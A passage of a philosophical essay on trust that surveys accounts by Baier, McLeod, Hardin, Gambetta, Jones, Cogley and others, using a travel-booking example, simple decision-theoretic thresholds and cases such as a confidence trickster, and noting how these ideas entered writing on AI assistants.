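# Trusting someone to do something: competence, willingness and vulnerability, among people and among AI agents

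## Trusting someone to do something

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on. A patient trusts a surgeon, a parent trusts a childminder, and a visitor asking for directions trusts a stranger not to mislead her. Psychologists, sociologists and lawyers wrote extensively about trust before moral philosophers did. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained of "a strange silence on the topic" in her own tradition, and much of the philosophical work on trust since then responds to hers or builds on it. The central questions are what trust is, how it differs from merely counting on something to happen, and when a person has good reason to trust.

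Suppose A wants to spend four days in Lisbon in May but has no time to arrange the trip. She asks B, a friend who travels often, to book the flights and a hotel for no more than £900, and gives him her card details to pay with. Trust researchers call A the trustor and B the trustee.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod gives three conditions for A to trust B to do something. A must be vulnerable to B, and to betrayal in particular. A must also rely on B to be both competent and willing to do it. McLeod calls each condition relatively uncontroversial in the accompanying *Notes to Trust*, but philosophers disagree about why A should expect B to be willing.

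A is vulnerable first because B might book nothing or book the wrong week, and she could then lose her money, her four days, or both. She could reduce the risk by asking to see every option, or by keeping the card details to herself and paying at the last step. But trusting someone requires being content to leave them some freedom. McLeod suggests that past some threshold, the more A monitors and constrains B, the less she trusts him, and that if something guaranteed he would come through, she would not need to trust him at all.

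A would be entitled to feel betrayed if B spent her money on himself, but only disappointed if her alarm clock failed on the morning of the flight. Baier uses this difference to distinguish trust from other kinds of dependence: those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down.

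What philosophers call therapeutic trust does not fit this well. Parents sometimes leave teenagers in charge of the house or the car, believing that the teenagers may well abuse the privilege but hoping that being trusted will make them more responsible over time. The parents certainly risk loss, but it is less clear that they risk betrayal, since they half expected the teenagers to abuse the privilege. McLeod treats the case as an arguable exception to the rule.

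Competence is the ability to do the particular thing one is trusted to do. To book A's trip, B has to be able to compare fares, read a cancellation policy and notice that the cheap airport is ninety minutes from the city, but he doesn't have to be good at anything else. The relevant skills can be moral as well as practical. The philosopher Karen Jones points out that someone we trust to be honest or caring has to know what honesty or care would require. Willingness is separate from competence, and A needs B to have both. B might be excellent at booking trips but never get round to this one, or he might be eager to help but likely to get the dates wrong.

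Trust of this form also has a direction. A may trust B with the trip and C with her cat, but not the other way round. B need not trust A in return. He may have insisted on using her card because he doubts that she would ever pay him back.

These points reached writing about AI through a few citations. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, describe trust as "always directional" (A could trust B with one task and C with another) and as involving, at a minimum, expectations about the trustee's competence and willingness. For both points they cite Mackenzie Graham's *Data for sale* (2021), a medical ethics article about giving companies access to patients' health records. Graham calls trust "a relation involving two people and a task", without describing it as directional, and gives the examples of a neighbour who walks the dog and a friend who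 keeps a secret. For competence and willingness, Graham cites Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), which is about trust between people. Manzini and colleagues take the remaining condition, vulnerability to betrayal, from Onora O'Neill's *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002).

This description is now used for AI assistants and the firms that build them, but it originally described trust between two people. Graham set it out to show that patients should not base their dealings with commercial companies on trust.

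### Trustworthiness, reliance and confidence

Trust is an attitude A has toward B, and B is trustworthy in a given matter if he deserves her trust in that matter. Either can exist without the other. A might trust a B who is already planning to spend her money, or, after a bad experience with someone else, refuse to trust a B who would have booked the trip perfectly. Graham describes a company that reliably disciplines staff for sexual harassment, but only to avoid bad publicity. Its employees may trust it to keep the workplace safe because they wrongly believe it cares about their safety. Their trust could be reasonable given the evidence they have. McLeod distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy.

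The philosopher Richard Holton defines relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will happen, whatever makes it happen. This definition helps explain the first of McLeod's conditions, because it allows A to rely on B and still feel vulnerable to him. She doesn't have to believe that he will do his part. She has to plan around the trip, for example by booking the days off work, and she can do that while having doubts. People rely in this sense on alarm clocks and buses as well as on friends, and it would be odd to demand an apology from a bus driver delayed by heavy traffic. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else. Proposals for what else it requires include a belief in the trustee's goodwill and a belief that he has made a commitment.

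Graham uses "confidence" to mean "assured reliance", which is acting as though something will happen because outside rules and guarantees make it likely. In Graham's example, a client hires a lawyer without knowing her motives. The lawyer may care only about money or reputation, but her degree and licence are evidence of her ability, and the client can seek a remedy in court if she fails in her duties. A driver likewise goes through a green light because of the system of traffic rules, without judging the characters of the other drivers. A could put herself in this position by buying her trip from a licensed agency that is legally obliged to refund her, instead of relying on B. The idea owes more to sociologists such as Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens than to philosophers, who rarely mention it when they write about trust.

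### What the task leaves to the trustee

A gave B a destination, a month and a limit of £900. She did not say what he should do if the only flight within the budget leaves at five in the morning, or if a better hotel would take the total to £910. A is counting on B to decide such things sensibly. Baier defines trust as letting others take care of something one cares about, where doing so calls for some discretion.

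A reader for the journal that published Baier's essay objected that some errands leave no discretion at all, such as when a parent sends a child to post a letter at the corner. Baier replied that life is full of surprises. Officials in Washington sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day as a security precaution, and in parts of Manhattan the boxes were regularly sealed after dark. A child who finds the box shut has to work out that he should bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge or wander across the city to find another box. This is a good reply because events can upset even the most careful instructions, and the child then has to use discretion.

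Discretion has limits, though, and people can fail by exceeding them. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He means well and may be right about the colour, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because the parents trusted him to look after the child, not to decorate the room. B would make the same mistake if he decided that A looked tired and booked her ten days in a cheaper resort, within the £900.

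Baier thinks that normal people learn the limits of what they are trusted with from cues, and two more of her cases show how subtle these cues are. In a library, she trusts the strangers among the shelves not to harm her. If one of them shoves her hard to get her out of the way of toppling books, she will be grateful, even if the shove hurts. If another seizes her from behind without injuring her, and explains that he wanted to teach her to be more careful, she will want to know what business it was of his. Both strangers were concerned for her safety, but she had trusted them only with her peace and safety at that moment, not with her long-term education in caution.

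B can also use the freedom that lets him rescue a booking to hide a bad one. Suppose he puts A in his cousin's overpriced hotel and tells her that everything else was full. She sees only the outcome and his account of it. Baier regards this as the special vulnerability of trust, since the trustor may not yet have noticed a harm, or may mistake ill will for honest misjudgment. Baier adds that wider discretion makes it harder to tell whether the trustee has failed at all, so both sides need some tact and some readiness to forgive. The relationship will soon end if the trustor is unforgiving and the trustee bristles at criticism.

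Graham designs rules meant to make trust unnecessary, but they too leave room for discretion. A regulation might require companies to test their medical algorithms on data that represent the population the algorithms will serve. Regulators may be unable to specify in advance whether a given dataset is representative enough for a given use. Somebody, in Graham's proposal an independent regulator, has to interpret the rule, and the public has to trust them to do it. If that is right, confidence and trust are less like alternatives than their definitions suggest, because rules can cover only what someone can specify beforehand, and the rest of the task requires trust.

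### Whether trust needs a task

Russell Hardin, a political theorist, wrote that "trust is generally a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X". Every case so far has had this form, with X involving a trip, a letter or a child. Philosophers call this three-place trust because the sentence has three gaps to fill. They contrast it with two-place trust, where A trusts B, and there is also a one-place form, where A is a trusting person. Philosophers disagree about which of these is basic and which should be explained in terms of the others.

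Baier puts a valued thing in the third position, where Hardin puts an action, so on her version A trusts B with A's money and days off. This has some advantage in the babysitter case, since it directs attention to what was in the babysitter's care. Baier admits that the analysis will bring "some distortion and regimentation", because in some cases one has to strain to find anything for the third position. To fit the strangers in the library, she says that we trust them with the care of our autonomy, which is not how anyone would ordinarily put it. She claims only that the three-place form will help more than it hinders.

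Hawley treats the three-place form, "A trusts B to do something", as primary and uses it to explain "A trusts B", which sums up the things that A trusts B to do. If A had to trust B to do everything, nobody would trust anybody, since A does not trust even her closest friends to take out her appendix. Trusting B to do one thing is not enough, because A may trust a rival to repay a small debt without trusting him in general. On the workable version, A must trust B over a significant range of tasks, and the context of the remark settles the range. If A's sister asks "do you trust him?" on hearing about the card, the tasks have to do with money and arrangements. If she asks because A is thinking of making B a guardian to her children, the tasks are different and far more demanding.

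Paul Faulkner, in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* (2015), argues that the one-place and two-place forms of trust are fundamental, rather than the three-place form. One of his arguments is that a baby trusts its mother even though it has no concept of a task or a commitment and cannot reason about whether she will meet one. Its trust therefore cannot consist in the sort of belief that A holds about B in the three-place form. If infant trust is real trust, then trust can exist before the concepts and reasoning that the three-place form requires.

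I think Faulkner's argument from infants is weaker than it looks, because Baier gives infants as much weight as he does and still describes trust in three-place terms. She holds that other trust grows out of infant trust, and that no account of trust may demand concepts a child could not have. Yet she lists the goods that a parent looks after, among them food, shelter, health and affection. The infant case rules out only a demanding theory of what the trustor must believe. A defender of the three-place form can say that a baby trusts its mother to feed it in a thin sense that requires no idea of commitment. But trust this thin is hard to distinguish from a dog's expectation of its dinner, which many would class as mere reliance.

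The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton (2017), along with Faulkner, among the critics of the three-place model. They compare trust with love and friendship. If A loves B, we don't ask what she loves him to do, because love is an attitude to a person. The particular things that A does for B, or accepts from him, follow from that attitude. On the two-place view, trust works the same way. A hands over her card details because she trusts B, and the trip is merely an occasion for doing so.

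The two-place view captures something about close relationships, where people often trust first and find out later what they have trusted each other with. As a general account, it has trouble with ordinary exceptions. "I trust him, but not with money" makes sense, while "I love him, but not with money" barely does. A defender of the view could answer that the first sentence only limits what A will entrust to B and leaves her underlying attitude to him intact. That may be true of old friends, but it is harder to believe when B is a plumber and A's only attitude to him concerns his work.

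Jones argues that the three-place model has a different problem, which is that it misses a background sense of safety among other people. She calls this basal trust and says that terror often destroys it. Someone who no longer feels able to board a train after an attack has lost this sense of safety without withdrawing trust from a particular person over a particular task. The three-place model does seem to leave this out. But it is a further question whether a general feeling of security is the same attitude as A's trust in B or only shares its name. Some philosophers would say that trust comes in several forms, with no single form underlying the rest.

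The choice of form affects whether there is a middle ground between trusting and distrusting someone. On the three-place view, if A has never considered whether an acquaintance, C, could book her a holiday, she neither trusts nor distrusts him to do it. McLeod reports that most philosophers accept this middle ground. Faulkner disagrees, holding that if trust is a standing attitude towards a person, losing it leaves distrust rather than just an absence of trust.

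Whether A's trust in B is a sum of separate judgments or trust in B himself also affects how much of it she should reconsider after a single failure. Suppose B goes £200 over the limit without asking. If her trust is a sum of separate judgments, she has grounds to revise the one about money, and perhaps some related ones, while still telling him her secrets. If she trusts B himself, the overspending may bear on all of her trust. People react in both ways. Which reaction is reasonable probably depends on why he overspent. A learns little about whether B will keep her secrets if he was careless with a currency conversion, but she learns a good deal if he acted out of contempt for her instructions.

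Finally, competence is hard to explain without mentioning the task. Nobody is competent in general, and B's skill with fares is no reason to trust him to look after the cat. Even if Faulkner is right that the attitude to the person comes first, A still has to know what she is trusting B to do before she can judge whether he can do it.

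## Trust as an estimate of what the other will do

Before A hands over her card details, she estimates how likely B is to book the trip she asked for. According to one family of theories, her trust is only this estimate. In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning how likely one agent thinks it is that another will perform a certain action, when she cannot check the action beforehand and it affects what she does. Authors in systems analysis have repeated his wording so often that a contributor to MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, complained that they treat it as definitive.

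Another sociologist, James Coleman, devoted a chapter of *Foundations of social theory* (1990) to relations of trust. According to Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, Coleman sees trust as a disposition to rely on someone to meet a substantial need or interest, where the expected gains justify the possible losses. Karen Jones calls theories of this kind risk-assessment views.

Theories that treat trust as an estimate of what someone will do have several strengths. Trust comes in degrees, and so do probabilities. People ask for references and remember who let them down, which makes sense if they are trying to predict what someone will do. The same theory covers friends, plumbers and strangers. B might book the trip out of affection, or because he likes showing off his air miles, and A can be right about what he will do without knowing which. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization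 of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes the economists' version as one in which people attach probabilities to other people's future actions while trying to keep down the cost of information. A would then learn only enough about B to make up her mind.

### When the odds are good enough

Suppose a well-arranged trip would be worth G to A, a botched one would leave her worse off by L, and she neither gains nor loses if she doesn't ask B. Let p be the probability that B does what she asked. On average, relying on him is worth pG − (1 − p)L to her, which is above zero when p is greater than L/(G + L).

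Suppose that, on her own scale, A counts the trip as a gain of 20 and losing her money and four days as a loss of 80. She should then rely on B only if p is above 80/(20 + 80), or 0.8.

The rule is easy to adapt when A has another option. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) report a version that Snijders and Keren used in 1998 to measure the risk in a trust experiment. It divides the difference between the safe outcome and the bad one by the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. If a licensed agency would sell A a dull but adequate trip worth 10 to her, she needs p above (10 + 80)/(20 + 80), or 0.9, before B is the better choice. If the alternative is another week at her desk, which she values at −20, p only has to be above 0.6. These figures assume that A is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average result.

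A can also reduce L. If her card company would refund half of what she might lose, L falls to 40 and the threshold to two thirds. This need not insult B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a parent who buys extra insurance before lending the car to a teenager for a summer job, and still trusts the teenager with it. According to Cook, in *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Carol Heimer similarly divides responses to problems of trust into reducing uncertainty about others and reducing one's own vulnerability to them. Heimer thinks that traditional societies mostly reduce uncertainty, while modern ones, with their contracts and insurance schemes, more often reduce vulnerability.

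Gambetta and Coleman disagree about whether taking a long shot on someone counts as trust. If the stakes are reversed, so that A stands to gain 80 and lose only 20, relying on B is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.2. Suppose A estimates p at 0.3. Coleman would count her willingness to go ahead as trust, while Gambetta would say that her trust in B is low and she relies on him anyway because she has little to lose. Gambetta's description is closer to how people talk. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone lends £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repaying debts and hopes for the best. The loan may be sensible, but the lender stopped trusting the relative years ago.

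If trusting were just taking a bet, people's attitudes to betting should affect how readily they trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser collect mixed evidence on this. Eckel and Wilson had people play a simplified investment game, in which one player decides whether to hand money over to another. Players' decisions varied with how much they described themselves as seeking sensation, but not with how they gambled for money. Ashraf and colleagues also found no relation between choices among risky options and trust in the investment game. These results are a bigger problem for the idea that trust is a gamble than for Gambetta's definition, since two people with the same taste for risk can still disagree about p.

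### Able and willing

A single figure for p doesn't show why B might fail. If a is the probability that he is able to book the trip properly, and w is the probability that he is willing to if he is able, then p is a times w. For a skilled but half-hearted B, a might be 0.95 and w 0.8. For a keen but muddled B, the figures might be reversed. Both pairs give a p of 0.76, just short of the 0.8 that A needs, so by the rule she should keep her card in either case.

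But the remedies differ. The half-hearted B needs an incentive, such as dinner afterwards. Lessons in reading fare conditions wouldn't be enough, because even if they made him certain to be able, p would only reach 0.8, which isn't above the threshold. The muddled B needs the lessons, because even a reward that made him certain to be willing would only raise p to 0.8. In either case, the lower figure has to rise above 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, before A should go ahead.

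The split also affects what A should conclude if she takes the chance and the trip falls through. With the half-hearted B, the chance of failure is 0.24, of which 0.19 comes from unwillingness, so she can be nearly 80 per cent sure that he didn't bother. With the muddled B, she can be 83 per cent sure that he tried and couldn't manage it. Gambetta could accept this and let A keep two estimates, which she multiplies when she has to decide. But he could not then say that her trust consists only of the product, since two people with the same product can need such different treatment.

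Of the two estimates, w is usually the harder to make, because B can show A his past bookings, but anyone can sound willing. As Cook explains, Gambetta's later work with Michael Bacharach distinguishes the primary problem of trust, whether A can trust B to do something, from a secondary one, whether she can trust the signs that he is trustworthy. People often rely on signs such as a shared clan or home town, which an opportunist can mimic. Toshio Yamagishi's experiments suggest that generally trusting people are no more gullible than suspicious people, and are better at picking out which partners will cheat. This supports the view that trust is an estimate, since on that view people should be able to trust highly while paying close attention to risk.

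### Hardin's encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin wanted A to have a reason for thinking B willing, not just a probability. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002; cited under "trust" by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records), he says A trusts B because she thinks he values continuing their relationship and so has his own reasons to take her interests into account. Hardin writes, "You encapsulate my interests in your own interests." Cook adds that B may also do this because he identifies so closely with A that her welfare matters to him, so the account covers mothers and children as well as business partners. It leaves out people who help purely because it is the right thing to do.

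Hardin's account excludes threats, which a bare probability estimate does not. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, reports Hardin's example of holding a gun to someone's head. The person will almost certainly obey, so p is close to 1, but on Hardin's account this isn't trust because the victim has no wish to continue the relationship.

His account also helps A to predict when B's good behaviour will stop. Suppose that each further dealing with A is worth 10 to B, and that after each one there is a 90 per cent chance of another. He can then expect nine more on average, worth 90 in all. If cheating would end the friendship, he would be worse off if he cheated her for a gain of 50, but better off if he cheated her for 100. If he is about to emigrate and this is their last dealing, he has no future dealings to lose, so he would gain by cheating her even for 50. And if both of them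 know in advance which dealing will be the last, A won't rely on him in that one. He then gains nothing by behaving well in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dealing, back to the first.

B also loses the friendship only if A finds out that he cheated. If he has an even chance of hiding a payment from his cousin's overpriced hotel, he loses 45 on average by cheating, which is less than the 50 he gains. Hardin's account is therefore weakest where B has the most discretion.

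The Orma, who herd cattle in northeastern Kenya, faced a version of this problem. Herd owners used to send their sons with the cattle to remote camps, but the sons are now at school, so the owners have to entrust the animals to hired men whom they cannot easily watch. Jean Ensminger, whose fieldwork Cook recounts, found that owners pay these herders more than the market wage and treat some of them as adopted sons. A herder who shirks has more to lose than he would elsewhere, and Ensminger takes this to support Hardin's view. The wage fits that view very well, but it is harder to explain why the two sides later stop keeping close accounts and become loyal to the relationship itself. Hardin could describe this loyalty as identification with the owner's interests, although his view rules out less as he counts more motives as "interest".

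### The employer with a bad reason

Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them, but he wants to keep them so that he can daydream about having sex with them. The women don't know this. He takes enough of their interests into account to keep them there, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified without putting the relationship at risk. On Hardin's definition he appears trustworthy. McLeod thinks the women would disagree if they knew the main reason he employs them, and she concludes that Hardin has described only reliability.

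The case is at least as serious a problem for Gambetta's and Coleman's accounts. The women can count on decent treatment and they benefit from it, so p is high and the stakes favour relying on him. On a risk-assessment view, trust requires nothing more. *Demoralising Trust*, which defends a rival account, objects more generally that what these theories call trust could also be called reliance. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by him without thinking about his motives, but someone who trusts him to turn up for an appointment is also judging his reasons for coming.

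Hardin can partly answer this objection. His definition concerns whether B takes A's interests seriously "in the relevant matter", so he can say that the employer is trustworthy about pay and holidays but not about respect. He can also say that the women have a practical reason to care about the motive, since an employer who stops daydreaming about a woman may stop treating her well.

Neither answer seems to be enough. Suppose that the employer's fantasies are completely dependable, and that the women find out about them and know that their jobs are safe. They have no reason to lower their estimate of how he will treat them, yet they could naturally say that they no longer trust him. If they are right, a trustee's motive matters in itself, and not only as evidence of what he will do next. A defender of the estimate view has to say that the women are really talking about something else, such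 as contempt or disgust.

As a compromise, Paul Faulkner recognises two kinds of trust, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Predictive trust is relying on someone and believing they will do what they are relied on to do. Affective trust adds the expectation that the trustee ought to be dependable and will be dependable for that reason, and only this kind can be betrayed. On this view, the women could still trust their employer predictively after they had stopped trusting him affectively. Gambetta's account covers predictive trust, but most philosophers are more interested in affective trust.

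### Cooperation among strangers

The best defense of Gambetta and Coleman is that they were trying to explain something else. Gambetta's definition comes from a volume subtitled *Making and Breaking Cooperative Relations*. For someone who wants to know how people come to cooperate, and why they sometimes fail to, a motive matters only if it changes what they do.

Nickel develops this reply from a remark of Hardin's, using an experiment called the Trust Game. Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80, and he can then return some of the money or none of it. If she expects either $40 back or nothing, she stands to gain or lose $20, so by the decision rule she should pay when p is above one half. In Nickel's version, she thinks George will return money because he believes she is his enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would deny that this is trust, but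 Nickel argues that the results would be the same if she had believed George was good-hearted. If the exchange goes well, the two may settle into a habit of dealing with each other, and if it goes badly, Francesca may look for a rule or a contract to protect her next time.

His historical example is the French explorer La Salle's arrival at an Illinois settlement. La Salle's men landed from eight canoes, guns in hand. After the initial panic, two Illinois chiefs came forward with a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that signalled peace, and La Salle displayed one of his own. Soon the French were sitting in the camp while their hosts fed them by hand. The two sides had never met and had little reason to believe in each other's goodwill. Nickel thinks that philosophers who say trust includes such a belief have two bad options. They can deny that there was any trust in the camp, but then trust has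 no part in explaining how the cooperation began. Or they can credit both sides with attitudes that they probably didn't have and couldn't have justified.

Coleman's version of the view has a weakness that Gambetta's avoids. If trust is whatever disposes people to rely on each other, then saying that people cooperate because they trust each other explains little. Nickel raises this worry and answers that Coleman means only to leave open which motives count, so that researchers can find out. Gambetta doesn't need this defence, because we can ask Francesca for her estimate before she decides and then see whether it predicts her choice.

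However, it is hard to see what La Salle could have based his estimate on, since he had no record of past dealings with the Illinois. Economists can still assign him a probability, because on their theory people can attach one to any future event, but it would be little more than a guess. Nickel gives better reasons for relying on the other side. Each side knew that the other belonged to a larger group that might retaliate, and that they might need one another again. Hardin emphasises these considerations, and they explain the meal in the camp better than a probability alone does.

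Nickel claims only that a theory of trust is better if it can also explain cooperation, not that this settles what the word "trust" means. He also thinks philosophers are too quick to appeal to the difference between trust and reliance. "I trust" and "I rely on" can both be translated into Dutch as *ik vertrouw*, so the intuition behind the employer case may not be universal. That seems a weak reason to dismiss the intuition, since Dutch women would presumably object to such an employer too.

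Hardin's account has more trouble with Nickel's observation that people often cooperate in one-off versions of the Trust Game. Hardin cannot explain this cooperation by the wish to keep a relationship going, because the players are strangers who will never meet again. Coleman can allow for it, because he counts internalised norms among people's reasons.

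## Trust as reliance on goodwill

Annette Baier thinks that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards us. This can explain why the women in McLeod's example might stop trusting their employer once they knew his motive, since he behaves well for a reason other than goodwill.

### Leaving things within reach

Baier's argument starts from the things people care about. She can't guard her stamp collection at all hours, or take her rubber tree with her when she travels, so somebody else has to look after them. Nobody can create or maintain the most important goods alone, including health, reputation and children, as well as things people can only have together, such as conversation and chamber music. Anyone who helps with these things has to get close enough to damage them. A childminder, for example, could hurt a child far more easily than a passer-by could.

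People have to let others into positions from which they could do harm. This isn't yet trust, since someone can depend on others and be terrified of them. Someone who trusts accepts the vulnerability and feels confident that the other person won't take advantage of it. In Baier's first definition, trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She counts a lack of goodwill alongside ill will, which makes sense, since a house-sitter can kill a rubber tree through indifference as well as malice. For the trust to be reasonable, A needs good grounds for confidence in B's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference from him. The weaker standard is much easier to meet, and under it a good deal of trust between strangers counts as reasonable.

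Her shop example separates goodwill from other reasons people behave well. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They still rely on the shop but no longer trust it. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions, while trusting him to want them to come to no harm, at least as long as this doesn't cost him any profit. A shopkeeper whose concern stops there has very little goodwill. If he found a contaminated batch that nobody could trace to his shop, he might sell it, because throwing it out would lose him money. Customers who trust him to throw it out assume he has more goodwill than that.

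People depend on one another's psychology in many ways that involve no trust. A comedian needs the audience to laugh, and a blackmailer needs his victim to be afraid. The goodwill involved in trust doesn't have to be admirable, since two burglars can wish each other well. Baier points out that conspiracy and exploitation thrive on trust just as fellowship does, and the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry question the assumption that goodwill is a moral motive.

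Goodwill can also improve how a trustee uses discretion. In Greek villages and small Austrian towns, Baier's postmen read her postcards and told her the news as they handed them over. Their curiosity could have made blackmail easy. But because they took an interest in her plans, they knew when she had moved and brought her post to the new address without instructions.

### Jones's revision

Karen Jones revised this account in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). Zac Cogley quotes her definition in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012). For A to trust B, she must be optimistic that his goodwill and competence will extend to the domain of their dealings, here travel and A's money. She must also expect that the thought of her counting on him will move him "directly and favorably".

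The second part of Jones's account requires A to expect that her reliance on B will make a difference to him. It isn't enough for her to expect to benefit from kindness he shows everybody. Her reliance needn't outweigh everything else. If B's father has a stroke on the evening when B meant to book the flights to Lisbon, A has no reason to think badly of B for forgetting to book them. But she wouldn't trust him if she thought he would always consider her reliance and always find something more important.

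Jones compares trusting to hoping rather than to predicting, because she wants to explain how trust changes the way people interpret evidence. Othello trusts Iago, so he misses signs of danger that would be obvious to anyone less biased in Iago's favour. Emotions have a similar effect. Someone who resents a neighbour is slow to notice that the neighbour is treating her fairly.

Cogley replies that beliefs can bias people in the same way. In what psychologists call the halo effect, people who find someone likeable tend to credit them with other good qualities, and this doesn't require hope. He also thinks that hope is too weak for trust. His example is Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband John, an American politician, had an affair. She might decide not to check up on him while he travels because she believes he will be faithful. Or she might doubt it, but decide that checking would make it harder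 to keep up a brave face for the children, and hope for the best. Cogley thinks she trusts him only in the first case, so he replaces Jones's optimism with belief. His example is a stronger objection to hope than to optimism, because people can hope for what they think unlikely, while an optimist usually expects things to go well.

### The confidence trickster

Richard Holton objected that people can rely on someone's goodwill without trusting them, as a confidence trickster does when he counts on a kind woman to hand over her savings. Cogley argues that Jones's second condition doesn't exclude the trickster. He imagines Bernie Madoff, who paid earlier investors with money from new ones, telling a woman that he has raised most of the capital for a wonderful deal and that it will collapse without her. Madoff believes that she is kind and able to pay, and that she will help because he is counting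 on her, so he meets every condition in Jones's definition. Yet if she turned him down, he would look for somebody else, and it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed.

Holton himself proposed that A trusts B when she relies on him from the "participant stance", the stance people take towards others as responsible agents whom they can thank or resent. Pamela Hieronymi developed the idea. In her version, A thinks about B's reasons for booking the trip, much as she would work out what to do herself, and so comes to believe that he will book it. She doesn't treat his stated intention as evidence, the way she would treat a weather forecast.

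Cogley objects that people can attend to each other's reasons without any trust. At a four-way stop, he relies on the other drivers because he knows they want to avoid crashes and fines. Suppose one of them told him this herself when he interviewed her for a road survey. If she then pulls out in front of him, he may be angry, but she hasn't betrayed him. Madoff, too, may know exactly why his victim is likely to invest. Holton could say that the participant stance also includes a readiness to feel betrayed, which Cogley and Madoff both lack in these cases. This gives the right answer about both of them, but it doesn't explain why that readiness would be out of place in their cases and not in A's.

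Cogley finds the explanation in relationships. He suggests that to feel betrayed is to be angry, sad or disgusted because someone has ruptured an important relationship. Friends, lovers, and parents and children have claims on one another, so someone whose friend slights her can appeal to the friendship in protest. On his final account, A therefore needs two beliefs to trust B. She must believe that she can count on his goodwill and competence in a certain domain because he will be moved by her counting on him. She must also believe that he owes her this goodwill because of their relationship. Madoff only pretends to be a friend and knows that his victim owes him nothing, so he doesn't trust her.

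To trust B, A only has to believe that she has such a relationship with B. Cogley describes a man who cheats on his partner but counts on the partner to stay faithful, and says that this man trusts his partner, although unreasonably. It seems to follow that a trickster vain enough to think his victims owe him their savings also trusts them. He might really feel betrayed if one of them refused, which makes this conclusion less odd.

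Baier could also answer Holton with her suggestion that proper trust survives when both people become aware of it. The trickster's reliance would not, because his victim would stop being kind to him as soon as she knew what he wanted her kindness for. But this is a test of whether trust is proper, and Holton's point was that the trickster doesn't trust his victim at all.

### Unwelcome trust

Being trusted can be a burden. Suppose a colleague whom B has met twice asks him to plan her honeymoon because he seems so kind. B objects to her counting on him, though not to her good opinion of him. If trust were only confidence in someone's goodwill, he would have no reason to object to being trusted.

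Jones's second condition explains this well. When the colleague trusts B, she expects her reliance to move him, and he can find that expectation unwelcome while enjoying the compliment. On Cogley's theory, she has also mistaken a slight acquaintance for a relationship that gives her a claim on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions trust that is unwelcome because it is immoral, as when someone trusts another person to hide a murder. Even if the two are close friends, the trustee has good reason to refuse.

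Baier accepts that people can force their trust on others, but she thinks that proper trust gives the trustee some chance to accept it or to warn the trustor off. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of work she published in 2012, Jones thinks that B may do nothing wrong by refusing trust he never asked for. But she thinks a fully trustworthy person would tell the colleague that her trust was misplaced and invite her to withdraw it, preferably early enough for her to find a travel agent.

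Goodwill can also be insufficient for trust when the person who has it holds different values. A might have a generous aunt who would gladly take the £900 and spend it on a pilgrimage, believing that this would do A more good than Lisbon. A can be certain of her aunt's benevolence and still not trust her with the booking. In response to such cases, some philosophers, including McLeod and Bernd Lahno, have made an expectation of shared values, norms or interests part of trust.

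### Trusting strangers

These cases suggest that goodwill isn't enough for trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Onora O'Neill argues that it isn't necessary either, since we can trust people without presuming that they have goodwill, as we arguably do with strangers. A visitor who asks a stranger for directions doesn't know whether he likes tourists, and she may not care. Similarly, a patient can trust a surgeon who plainly finds her tiresome.

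Baier's account allows a reply, because she had said that the goodwill may be minimal. Her examples include soldiers who trust the enemy not to shoot when they put out a white flag, and British burglars and police who used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons. None of them need to like each other. Jones, in 1996, allowed that goodwill might come from friendly feelings towards us, but also from general benevolence, honesty or conscientiousness, so the surgeon's conscientiousness would be enough.

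McLeod has proposed replacing goodwill with moral integrity, so that the visitor presumes the man has integrity or is at least committed to common decency. Her critics object that this makes trust too moral. People can plausibly expect decency from a passer-by, but the trust between two burglars dividing their takings is less likely to depend on it.

Cogley's theory has the most trouble with strangers, because he ties trust to relationships. In his example, a dry cleaner returns a customer's new shirt with a tear in it. She will normally be angry and disappointed without feeling betrayed, so he says she didn't trust the dry cleaner in the sense that interests him. If she does feel betrayed, he thinks it must be because years of friendly conversation have led her to see the dry cleaner as more than someone she does business with. He leaves open whether patients have the right kind of relationship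 with their doctors.

By this standard, the visitor doesn't trust the man she asks for directions, unless strangers already owe each other goodwill. Yet if he sent her the wrong way for fun, she could reasonably feel wronged by him, as she couldn't by a misprinted map. Cogley's condition rules out the trickster, but it also rules out many people who seem to trust strangers.

### Why Jones gave up goodwill

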